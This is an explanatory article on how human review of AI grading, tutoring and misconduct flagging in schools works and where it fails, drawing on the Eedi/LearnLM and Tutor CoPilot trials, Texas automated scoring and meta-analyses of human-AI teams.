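# Human oversight of automated decisions in education: how it is meant to work and where it fails

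## What schools automate, and the argument for a human check

Human oversight of automated decisions in education means that a teacher, examiner or administrator checks software's output about a student and can change it. This software drafts feedback, scores essays, answers pupils' questions, reports suspected cheating and helps to sort applicants. A decision counts as automated when the software makes it outright, or makes it in practice because the person in charge passes on the output unchanged.

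Singapore's Education Ministry built Markly, a tool that drafts comments on students' essays. By September 2026, geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges could use it, and some schools were piloting it in English, history and social studies. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes how Ghazali Abdul Wahab, lead teacher for English at Canberra Secondary School, uses it. He first marks three to five scripts in detail so that the tool can copy his style. Markly then drafts comments on the others, and he has to review, edit or reject them before any student sees them. His students can get through six drafts of one assignment in about three weeks, which he reckons would have taken most of a term if he had marked them by hand. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off and grades the finished work himself.

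Other teachers accept a drafted grade as well. Three students at the National University of Singapore (NUS) developed Ren, a tool that drafts grades and comments from the teacher's own marking criteria. Teachers approve every one before release. Chan (2026), in *NUS students create AI marking tool for teachers*, reports that marking written work from 490 computing students once took the lecturer Lee Boon Kee and his assistants six weeks. Ren's first pass takes five minutes. The teacher then has many drafted marks to approve, most of them plausible.

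Singapore's official policy is that a person checks AI grading. In a parliamentary reply, *Guidelines for IHL Educators When Using AI Tools for Grading and Assessment* (2026), the Ministry of Education said that lecturers stay "in-the-loop", review individual results and keep responsibility for the final grade. American guides ask for much the same, according to *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (Schwartz, 2025), but few American teachers were using AI to grade when the EdWeek Research Center surveyed them in fall 2024. About a third used AI tools at all. Of those, 13% used them to grade low-stakes work and 3% to grade high-stakes work.

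### Four kinds of decision

A tutoring message is anything that software writes to help a student learn, such as a hint, an explanation or a comment on a draft. A bad one can teach something false or give away an answer the student should have worked out. AI for Education's *AI + Education Weekly Update* noted that ChatGPT tends to give answers and rewrite students' work. Each failure is small and may go unnoticed. Singapore's online learning platform already has feedback assistants that respond to students immediately, and CNA's *Transforming Singapore classrooms with AI* describes a prototype chatbot that takes economics students' questions directly. Only the student is then in a position to notice a mistake, which is hard for someone who asked because they were confused. In one trial, human tutors could stop or edit each message before it reached the student.

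Wrong marks do more harm, and the harm is easier to trace. Texas uses a scoring engine for most of the written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR. In 2025 the Dallas school district asked for human rescoring of 59 tests from Thomas Jefferson High School, and 22 came back higher. Seven students moved from failing English to passing. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that some of them avoided a remedial class, one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and another moved to a simpler track toward graduation. The state has people review about a quarter of scores. Schools and parents have to catch errors in the rest, and they pay $50 per test if rescoring does not change the score. According to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), requests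 to rescore reading tests reached 64,489 in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores.

A misconduct flag is a software report that a student may have cheated, often produced by a detector that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The flag can harm a student before anyone has decided the case. Bergin (2025) describes Madeleine, a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who was on her final placement and applying for jobs when the university emailed to accuse her of using AI. WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* reports that students in her position faced six-month investigations, with the words "results withheld" on their transcripts. The university's internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases in 2024. Its deputy vice-chancellor called the figures substantially overstated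 and said that the university dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. The strain on students is also considerable. University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* presents a study of students who had gone through formal investigations.

Academic staff are supposed to notice when a detector wrongly flags a student's work. The University of Melbourne told Farrago, its student newspaper, that a detector's report alone cannot support an allegation and that staff must consider other evidence. Farrago's interviews with students, tutors and advocates suggest that staff often fail to distinguish the report from other evidence.

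Admission and placement decisions determine where a student studies, or at what level. NUS uses an AI tool to mark essays in two English tests for newly admitted students who lack the usual English qualifications. A wrong result could send a student to a course they do not need, or keep them out of one they do. Education Week (2006) reported that Rutgers University admitted seven more students and gave two others scholarships after the makers of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, corrected scoring errors that year. A rejected applicant could see the score but had no obvious way to tell that the scoring was faulty, so it was up to the people who ran the test to notice.

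### Where the person stands, and what the person does

In a *human in the loop* arrangement, an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. In Ren, for example, no grade reaches a student until a teacher approves it. In a *human on the loop* arrangement, outputs take effect by themselves while a person watches and can step in. Massachusetts scores the essays in its state tests, the MCAS, roughly this way. Software scores every essay, and people rescore 10% for comparison. Districts have a period to report anything odd, and the remaining scores stand.

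The number of people checking automated marking can fall. New Zealand's qualifications authority uses AI to mark national reading, writing and maths tests. A teachers' union paper, covered in the Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*, says the authority cut its human check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. Government Technology reports that New Jersey's education department has also moved away from having both a machine and a person evaluate each piece of writing.

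Real arrangements do not always fit one label. In the NUS English tests, the AI grades each essay twice, and people audit the results and examine borderline cases, according to The Star's *Lecturers at four Singapore universities use AI to grade students’ work* (2026). Borderline students therefore have a human in the loop, but whether the others do depends on how many scripts people audit. Two other Singapore universities use Gradescope, which groups similar handwritten answers so that an examiner can give the whole group one grade. A person chooses every grade but does not have to read every script closely.

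In a *review*, a person checks an output before it takes effect and approves, edits or rejects it. Ghazali reviews Markly's comment on a student's introduction when he reads it and sends it on, rewords it or deletes it. In an *override*, a person replaces the system's decision with their own. A teaching assistant who reads Ren's draft grade, disagrees and enters a different one has overridden it. Overrides can happen during review or long afterwards, as when a human scorer in Texas raises a mark that a student received weeks earlier.

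Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, and the *false override rate* is the share of right outputs the reviewer makes wrong. Suppose a tool drafts marks for 200 essays and gets 20 wrong. If the teacher corrects 12 of the 20, the catch rate is 60%. If the teacher also changes 18 of the 180 right marks to wrong ones, the false override rate is 10%.

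Schools and vendors rarely have either figure, because both require someone to determine independently which outputs were wrong. They usually have an acceptance rate instead. Ren's co-founder says that by the second or third assignment, teachers typically accept 80% to 90% of its comments unchanged. That could mean the comments are good or that the teachers have stopped reading closely.

### The argument in five premises

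People usually give the case for a human check in a sentence or two. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford whom Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*, quotes, wants teachers to keep reviewing AI feedback because AI can be biased and lacks context about the student. It is a sensible thought, but it takes a good deal for granted. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks of human intervention in general whether a person's presence brings accountability, or is largely symbolic. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

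1. Some outputs are wrong in ways that a teacher could recognise.
2. The reviewer has the information and the time to recognise them.
3. The reviewer will act against the system.
4. The change takes effect.
5. The reviewer's changes correct more than they spoil.

If all five hold, students get more accurate decisions from the software and a person together than from the software alone. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists similar points as assumptions that organisations make too easily. For example, organisations assume that operators have the authority to decide and a working way to override the system, and that people and machines do better together.

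"Wrong" needs a standard, and for essays the usual standard is another human marker. When Texas districts sued over automated scoring, they pointed to the many scores that had risen on rescoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister was unpersuaded. Rescoring, he wrote in July 2025, shows whether the machine and a person agreed, and not necessarily which of them was right. The 2026 figures give him some support, since people had assigned 42% of the scores that the state later raised, although computers score about three-quarters of written answers. (Human scorers may of course have received the harder essays to begin with.)

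Some marking errors are obvious. In 2025 a fault in the Massachusetts system led it to misscore about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. A teacher in Lowell noticed that students' marks did not fit their work, and an assistant superintendent rerated one essay from zero to six out of seven, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). AI for Education adds that the software had penalised students for omitting quotation marks that they had included. Other errors are much harder to see. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports a test of two versions of ChatGPT on 50 bioscience essays. One AI mark differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100, but more generally weak essays gained marks and strong ones lost them. A Cambridge-led team found the same shift toward the middle with newer models on 761 psychology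 essays. An essay worth 75 typically came out a few points lower, according to 24 Канал's summary of the study, *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*. A teacher would spot a 40-point gap at once, but would have little chance of noticing a difference of a few points on a single script.

Teachers often know things about a student that the software does not. Singapore's universities and colleges remove personal identifiers from student work before an AI grading system processes it, so a teacher who recognises the writer can use knowledge the system lacks. Finding time for the check is harder, because saving time is usually the reason for buying the tool. Texas officials estimate that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Claudia Muellauer, a teacher in Austria, reviewed AI comments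 properly. She cut the irrelevant ones, added encouragement and rewrote passages in her own words. Avvenire's *Gli studenti non vogliono compiti corretti dall'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that a five-minute correction grew to fifteen or twenty minutes. At fifteen minutes a script, a class of 40 would take ten hours, compared with three hours and twenty minutes at her old pace.

A reviewer who notices an error may still not correct it. The EDPS paper mentions fear of the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right, and a feeling of being unqualified to challenge it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong output because a machine produced it, can keep a reviewer from doubting the output at all. A fee can also discourage people from asking for a review. The principal of Thomas Jefferson High, where most students come from low-income families, thought parents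 there were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion, but the Dallas district took that risk for them.

Even a determined reviewer is an effective check only if they can change the outcome. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. In Texas, a rescorer can raise a mark but cannot lower it. Corrections must also come in time, because dismissing an allegation does not reopen a job application that closed during the investigation.

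A wrong mark is corrected only if each of the first four premises holds in turn. If each holds 80% of the time, then out of 100 wrong marks a teacher could recognise 80, does recognise 64, acts on 51, and sees about 41 corrected. If any one premise fails completely, no errors are corrected, however well the others hold. For example, even a conscientious teacher will correct nothing if they have no authority to change marks or only thirty seconds to check each script.

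The fifth premise can fail even when the chain holds, because a reviewer who changes marks will sometimes change right ones. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when

*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *f*.

The teacher with 200 essays fails this test, because correcting 12 marks and spoiling 18 leaves 26 wrong, where the software alone had left 20. The condition gets stricter as the software improves. If the 1,400 faulty Massachusetts scores had been the only wrong ones, reviewers who reread all 750,000 essays and corrected every faulty score would still have increased the total number of errors if they spoiled more than about one in 535 of the correct scores. But this count treats all errors alike, and correcting a zero that should have been a six is surely worth several one-point errors elsewhere.

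## Review before release: tutors who approve, edit or choose AI messages

Maths tutoring by text chat is a good place to study human review because the platform can store both the software's draft and the message the tutor sent. Two randomised trials have tested this kind of review. In one, a tutor had to act on every draft before the student saw anything. In the other, tutors wrote their own messages and could ask the software for suggestions.

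### A draft for every turn

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that Google ran with Eedi, whose maths platform hundreds of British secondary schools use in lessons. The trial lasted seven weeks, from May to June 2025, and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. The software was LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for teaching.

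Students who got the first question of a short unit wrong received help. Eedi's questions have four options, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception, so a student's answer suggested what they had misunderstood. The help was a pre-written hint for 91 students and a chat with a tutor for the other 74. For each chat session, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor would write alone or supervise LearnLM.

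In a supervised session, the platform sent LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception and the conversation so far. LearnLM then drafted one short line, usually a question meant to help the student find the mistake, because its instructions ruled out giving the answer. The message reached the student only after the tutor had approved the draft, edited it or written something else. The tutor had to keep revising until they would be satisfied to send the message as their own.

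Students had agreed beforehand that their tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of session, and LearnLM's instructions told it to pass as a named tutor. Students therefore had no cue to read some messages more sceptically than others, and the tutor was the only person checking them.

Tutors acted on 3,617 drafts. They sent 2,691 (74.4%) unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. The abstract's figure of 76.4% also counts changes of one or two characters as approval. Most of those changes removed or swapped an emoji. The median change altered 59 characters, or a few words.

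The tutors' edits had more to do with teaching than with mathematics. In 44.3% of edits, they adjusted the pace, typically because LearnLM kept generating questions after the student had found the answer and wanted to leave. One tutor said that students got frustrated and lost interest in the question. Another 33.6% of edits made the facts or the context clearer. One tutor replaced a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant "in this context" with a question about how many students were in the class. A further 19.5% changed the tone. Tutors also sometimes had knowledge that LearnLM lacked. One liked to greet students she had already helped, which LearnLM could not do because it had no information about earlier sessions.

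### Suggestions on request

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested Tutor CoPilot, a button in the chat window of FEV Tutor, an American online tutoring company. Tutors write every message themselves unless they press the button for help. The system then takes up to ten recent messages and the lesson topic, replaces names with placeholders, and asks OpenAI's GPT-4 for replies. Its instructions to GPT-4 were developed by the researchers from experienced teachers' accounts of how they respond to mistakes. The tutor sees three suggestions, each following a different strategy, such as simplifying the question or offering a similar problem. They can edit one, ask for a new version, pick another strategy from a list, or ignore the suggestions and write their own reply.

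The trial ran from March to May 2024 in a school district in the southern United States, with students in grades 3 to 6 who had fallen behind in maths. The company randomly gave some tutors access to the button. The November 2025 version of the paper covers 783 tutors, 1,013 students and 4,136 sessions. *Tutor CoPilot*, the preprint by Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), gave 900 tutors and 1,800 students in its abstract, but those were counts from before the trial began. The later version includes only tutors and students who had sessions in the trial.

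Both versions cover the same sessions and report the same main result. The preprint also reported that tutors with access were less likely to give away the answer, but that difference is no longer statistically significant in the later analysis, which accounts for the same tutor and student meeting repeatedly.

Most sessions ended with a short test called an exit ticket. Students passed it in 62% of sessions with ordinary tutors and in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the button, a difference whose standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. Students of the lowest-rated third of tutors improved most, from 56% to 65%. Students of the best tutors gained little, but the difference between the two gains is uncertain (about 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13). End-of-year test scores showed no significant effect, but this is weak evidence because few students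 had spent much time with tutors who had the button.

The tutors did not often ask for help. Those with access pressed the button in 599 of their 2,014 sessions, and 149 of the 388 never pressed it. They used it a little over 2,000 times while sending more than 115,000 messages. So the trial mostly measured human tutoring with occasional assistance, and an approval rate would make little sense for it, because a tutor who never presses the button has not rejected anything.

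This arrangement has some advantages over Eedi's for catching errors. A tutor who asks for help has usually just read the student's message and thought about how to answer. The tutor also has to read the three suggested replies to compare them, and a wrong one does harm only if the tutor prefers it to the other two and to writing their own. In Eedi's design, approving the draft is the quickest way to get to the next student.

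But all three suggestions may rest on the same misreading of what a student has done, because Tutor CoPilot reads the chat and cannot see the whiteboard where students may do their working. The tutor can see the whiteboard and could notice the error. Tutors also said in interviews that some suggestions were "too smart" for the grade and that they had to simplify them.

Wang and colleagues report neither how many suggestions were wrong nor how many wrong ones tutors sent, so we can't tell how often tutors noticed false suggestions. The largest gains also came where checking was likely to be weakest. Some tutors valued the tool for helping them explain the difference between a mean and a median, and a tutor who needs that help may not notice when the explanation is slightly off. Judging by the exit tickets, the suggestions seem to have done more good than harm, but that could be true whether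 tutors filtered them carefully or sent whatever looked fluent.

### What the Eedi students learned

McKee and colleagues measured learning in three ways: whether the student got the same question right on a second try, whether they got any later question in the unit right, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. They call the last "knowledge transfer" because the next unit covers a new topic that builds on the old one. The table gives their estimates, adjusted for students' earlier performance, with 95% intervals in brackets.

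| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) |

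Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints on the first two measures and differed little from each other. On transfer, which attracted more attention, students in supervised sessions did 5.5 percentage points better than students whose tutors worked alone, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. McKee and colleagues estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised sessions were better. This is encouraging for a small trial, but the data are also compatible with no difference or a slight disadvantage.

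In a November 2025 press release, Eedi said that the AI had doubled the human tutor's impact, because tutors alone had beaten the hints by about 4.5 points and supervised sessions had beaten them by about 10. The interval for tutors alone runs from −0.7 to 9.7, so the claim of doubling rests on a very uncertain baseline. Eedi was more careful when it started its next trial, describing the first results in *Launched* as "signposts, not conclusions".

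The trial did not measure how much of the result is due to the tutors' checking, because no student received LearnLM's drafts without review. The supervised sessions combined the software's questions, the tutors' corrections and probably more time. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports, citing Bibi Groot of Eedi, that students had longer conversations on average in supervised sessions. The comparison may also understate LearnLM's contribution, because three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up teaching ideas from its drafts, and they could use those ideas when working alone.

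Some of the tutors' changes may have made messages worse. In one example, a student had the right answer, and LearnLM drafted a message asking the student to explain in their own words why it was right. The tutor replaced the request with the explanation. Wang and colleagues class asking for an explanation as a high-quality strategy and supplying one as a low-quality strategy, so by their standard the edit made the message worse. But the tutor may well have judged correctly that this student had had enough and would not have learned from the question. Deciding between these readings would require someone to judge both versions without knowing who wrote which. Until someone does that, the false override rate for these tutors is unknown.

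### What an approval rate shows

The approval rate, or the share of drafts that tutors send unchanged, measures neither how good the drafts are nor how carefully people check them. With *w* (the share of drafts that are wrong) and *c* (the catch rate) as before, let *g* be the share of right drafts that the tutor changes anyway, for better or worse. If every caught error is a changed draft, then

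share of drafts changed = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *g*.

In the Eedi trial, the left-hand side is 25.6%, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. If 25.6% of the drafts were bad and tutors changed exactly those, then *w* is 25.6%, *c* is 100%, *g* is zero, and review worked perfectly. But if only 1% of the drafts were bad, and tutors missed all of them while adjusting the tone of about 26% of the good ones, then review failed completely with the same approval rate of 74.4%.

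McKee and colleagues found five false statements, which they give as 0.1% of all drafts, and nothing harmful. If a draft also counts as wrong whenever a careful tutor would not send it, the tutors' edits suggest that quite a lot of drafts were wrong, mostly because they pressed the student too hard.

All five errors were in drafts that tutors had changed, but this doesn't show that tutors caught every error, because the team seems to have searched only those drafts. After the trial, a Gemini model sorted the edits by apparent purpose and two researchers refined its categories. Expert tutors then compared each original draft with the edited version and flagged anything false or harmful. McKee and colleagues say that they audited the full set of drafts, but they describe these steps only for the 926 that tutors had edited or rewritten. For the 2,691 that tutors approved unchanged, they give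 a count and don't describe a second reading.

Any error that a tutor missed would be among those 2,691 drafts, so 0.1% is a minimum and the catch rate is unknown. The next table shows how much a few missed errors would change these figures.

| Errors in drafts approved unchanged | Total errors | Share of all drafts | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.14% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.28% | 50% |
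| 15 | 20 | 0.55% | 25% |
| 45 | 50 | 1.4% | 10% |

The row with 15 missed errors is roughly what one would get if approved drafts contained errors as often as changed ones did. That is probably too pessimistic, since tutors who read the drafts at all should have left fewer errors in the ones they approved. The tutors were experienced maths teachers checking single lines of school maths, so they may have caught nearly every error. But rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. A second teacher could have checked by rereading all 2,691 drafts, which would have taken only about 22 hours at thirty seconds each. The team could also have planted known errors among the drafts and counted how many the tutors caught.

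The five errors also show that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Four of them took fewer than ten characters each to fix. One draft asked a student how they had found that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Another referred to three numbers when there were two. A third told a student that they had chosen "Certain" when they had chosen "Impossible", and a fourth had a stray Chinese word for "triangles" in an English sentence. The fifth gave a probability as 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the tutor rewrote most of that message.

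The correction from 2 to 3 changed a single character, so it counts as a "minimal" edit, and the 76.4% of drafts that needed almost no correction includes one with false mathematics. If a school set its software to ignore small edits when reporting how often teachers disagree with it, the report would miss such cases entirely. Changing a mark from 49 to 50 is also a small edit, but it can decide whether a student passes.

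Other accounts have made these figures sound stronger. In its press release, Eedi said that tutors had approved 82.3% of drafts with at most two characters changed, compared with 76.4% in the paper. The higher figure equals the sum of 74.4%, 5.5% and 2.4%, but these percentages can't be added together. The first is a share of all 3,617 drafts, while the other two are the shares of the 926 edits that changed one character and two characters. Eedi also referred to a full audit of all AI-generated messages. Black Enterprise then reported that the AI had made factual errors only 0.1% of the time. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a summary of both tutoring trials from a Stanford research initiative, concluded that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". A trial in which a tutor reviewed every message cannot support that conclusion, no matter how many messages the tutor approved.

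### Eleven seconds a draft

The argument for a human check also depends on the reviewer having time to recognise errors. McKee and colleagues could not measure this properly in the trial, because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and writing alone within the same hour. They later ran a simulation in which six tutors did their usual job and six others played students. A new session opened every minute until the tutor pressed a help button or left a "student" waiting for more than a minute. The researchers then counted how many conversations the tutor had open.

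Tutors working alone reached their limit at an average of 2.3 simultaneous conversations, while tutors supervising LearnLM reached theirs at 3.5. Supervised sessions took longer, 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, which offset part of the advantage. These figures work out to 41.2 sessions an hour for supervising tutors and 35.4 for tutors working alone.

A typical supervised session in the trial had about eight turns. If each turn was a draft, a tutor at this pace handled about 330 drafts an hour:

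3,600 seconds ÷ (41.2 × 8) ≈ 11 seconds a draft.

In those 11 seconds, the tutor has to read what the student wrote, recall which of three or four conversations this is, read the draft, decide, and type any changes. Drafts that need changing take longer. Tutors changed about a quarter of drafts in the trial, so if each of those took 25 seconds, they would have about six seconds for each draft they left unchanged, and any errors they missed would be in those drafts.

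The estimate is rough. If the eight turns include the student's messages, there are four drafts a session and the tutor has about 22 seconds for each. The 3.5 conversations are also the load at which tutors stopped coping, so a company with more tutors per student would give them longer. The drafts are very short. One read, apart from its emojis, "Nearly! −8 − 4 is?", which a maths teacher can check in a second or two. It takes longer to see that a correct question is the wrong one for this student, because the tutor has to reread the conversation.

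A small increase in review time would erase the saving from supervised tutoring, though. Assuming that a tutor costs £35.29 an hour, McKee and colleagues priced a session at £0.997 for a tutor alone and £0.861 with supervised AI, a saving of 13.6%. On those figures, the saving disappears if supervising tutors slow down to about 35.5 sessions an hour, or 12.7 seconds a draft at eight drafts a session. That is less than two seconds longer per draft than in the simulation. The simulation also did not test whether tutors at full load caught errors as well as they had in the trial, when they were probably less busy.

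### What it would save to remove the tutor

A supervised session costs £0.861, of which £0.0037 is for LearnLM and the rest is for the tutor's time. A thousand sessions would cost about £997 with tutors alone, £861 with supervised AI and £3.70 with unsupervised AI. Adding LearnLM to a tutor therefore saves about a seventh of the cost, and removing the tutor saves nearly all of the remainder. These figures leave out the platform and a company's other costs.

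A high approval rate is an obvious argument for dropping the review. If tutors send three-quarters of drafts unchanged, paying them to read every draft is justified only if they prevent enough harm in the remaining quarter to outweigh the cost. To show that they do, a company needs to know what would have happened to students who received the unedited drafts. Many would have had a slightly irritating conversation, and a few would have read something false. The trial does not show how many students read something false despite the review.

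The government plans to make AI tutoring tools available to schools in England by the end of 2027, and says they could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year. *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that it is unclear how involved human teachers and tutors will be. At Eedi's prices, one session for each of those children would cost about £387,000 with human supervision and about £1,700 without. The article also quotes Becky Francis, head of the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, as saying that evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy".

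Eedi's second trial is much larger than its first. In the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the company planned for 1,200 students in ten British schools, and 1,525 were taking part at the launch in spring 2026. Each student stays in one of four groups throughout, which should allow effects to build up in a way that the session-by-session design of 2025 did not:

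- The first group gets Eedi's ordinary videos and practice questions, with no conversation.
- The second chats with an AI tutor that has the question, the student's answer and the likely misconception.
- The third chats with an AI tutor that also has the student's history, including past misconceptions.
- The fourth chats with a human tutor who has no AI help.

In both AI groups, a human tutor reviews every message before the student sees it. Eedi Labs designed the trial chiefly to compare these two groups and find out whether giving the software more information about a student makes it more useful. The main outcome is a standardised maths test from outside the platform, which is a better measure of learning than a student's answer to the next quiz question. The registered outcomes cover learning, students' attitudes and tutors' experience, but not how often tutors catch the AI's mistakes.

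Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but did not appear to have published any by early October. If the two AI groups do well, schools will have much firmer evidence for supervised AI tutoring. They still will not know how much the supervision contributes, because the trial again has no group that receives the AI's messages unreviewed. There is a good ethical reason to leave that group out, since the participants are children and nobody yet knows how often unreviewed messages would be wrong. But Eedi could learn a good deal without exposing any children to unreviewed messages, by having independent teachers grade a random sample of the drafts its tutors approved.

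## Override: when a teacher replaces the system's decision, and whether that improves it

The tutor who changed a 2 to a 3 in one of LearnLM's drafts was editing an output, because the rest of the message stayed the same. Many classroom programs never require a teacher to approve anything. They set problems, give hints and move students through a course while the teacher walks around the room. In an *intervention*, the teacher steps in while such a program is running but leaves its decisions unchanged, for example by sitting down with a student who keeps making the same mistake. A teacher would override the program by moving a student to the next topic when the program has classified the student as not ready.

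An override improves a decision when the teacher is right about the case and the software is wrong. How often that happens depends on the teacher's judgement and on how often the software makes mistakes.

### The error rate after review

Let *e* be the machine's error rate and *h* the reviewer's catch rate (the *w* and *c* of the earlier formulas), with *f* still the false override rate. The error rate after review is then

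*E* = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term is the machine's errors that the reviewer missed, and the second is the right outputs that the reviewer spoiled.

Suppose a teacher corrects 60% of the software's wrong marks and wrongly changes 2% of its right ones. If the software marks 50 of 1,000 essays wrongly, the teacher corrects 30 of those marks but introduces 19 new errors, so review reduces the total from 50 errors to 39. If the software marks only ten of the 1,000 wrongly, the same teacher corrects six but introduces about 20 new errors, so review increases the total from ten to about 24.

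| Machine's error rate | Errors missed | Right marks spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 3.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

By the earlier condition, this teacher's review reduces errors only when the machine's error rate, *e*, is above *f*/(*f* + *h*), or about 3.2%. If a school replaced software with a 5% error rate with software that had a 1% error rate, the share of marks that were wrong after review would fall only from 3.9% to 2.4%. However good the software became, at least about 2% of marks would be wrong after review. At a machine error rate of 1%, review by a teacher who still caught 60% of errors would help only if the teacher changed fewer than about six in every 1,000 right marks to wrong ones.

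The values of *h* and *f* may change as the software improves, because teachers who find that it is usually right may override it less. But the break-even point depends only on the ratio of *f* to *h*, so a teacher who halves both (catching 30% of wrong marks and spoiling 1% of correct ones) still breaks even at 3.2%. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, this teacher leaves 1.7% of marks wrong, which is less damage than before but still worse than using the software alone. Teachers would help by becoming more selective and overriding the software only when they have good evidence that it lacked.

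A school should limit how far it takes this argument, which depends on knowing *e* in advance. A system with a low average error rate can develop a fault, as the Massachusetts essay scorer did, and a school that had stopped checking marks because they were usually right would be slow to find out.

### Experiments on people and AI together

Schools rarely know *h* and *f*, but laboratory studies have often measured something close. They compare the performance of people alone, the software alone, and people who can see the software's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

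The effect sizes are values of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive value means people and AI together did better than the comparison in that row.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
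| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with software than without it (first row), which is somewhat encouraging for a school whose teachers now mark alone. The last row is more relevant to a school that already has accurate software and is deciding whether teachers should be able to overrule it. When the AI alone was better than people alone, giving people the final say led to worse results than using the AI alone.

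Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. They illustrate this with an earlier study in which the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across different tasks. When sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right only 55% of the time alone, which is close to chance, and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

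In the bird task, the error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so the formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they spoiled any right answers. In the hotel review task, it rose from 27% to 31%. Even if people corrected none of the AI's mistakes, they must have spoiled at least 5.5% of its right answers, and if they corrected 30% of the mistakes, they spoiled nearly 17%. People could overrule the AI in both tasks, but doing so improved the results only in the task they were good at.

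In a decision task, a teacher chooses from a fixed set of options, such as which grade to give or whether to pursue a cheating flag. In a creation task, the teacher produces something open-ended, such as a comment on an essay. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and only 34 came from creation tasks. The interval for the average gain on creation tasks includes zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This evidence suggests that a teacher and a machine are more likely to do well together on feedback than on grades.

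These averages are a fair warning, but I would not apply them directly to a school, because the results varied enormously from one experiment to the next. The comparison also uses the better of two measured scores, which is slightly inflated on average because chance will sometimes have raised it. And laboratory participants seldom know anything about a case beyond what the software was given, whereas a teacher may have taught the student for two years.

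Most of these experiments predate current AI, but the same problem appears in a newer analysis restricted to generative AI, which has almost no studies in common with the first (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). But only 171 of those effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI working alone, and there the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

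AI agents carried out nearly all of this second analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they treat as a sanity check, and they want larger independent audits. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the first analysis, from 2024, but in the second they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

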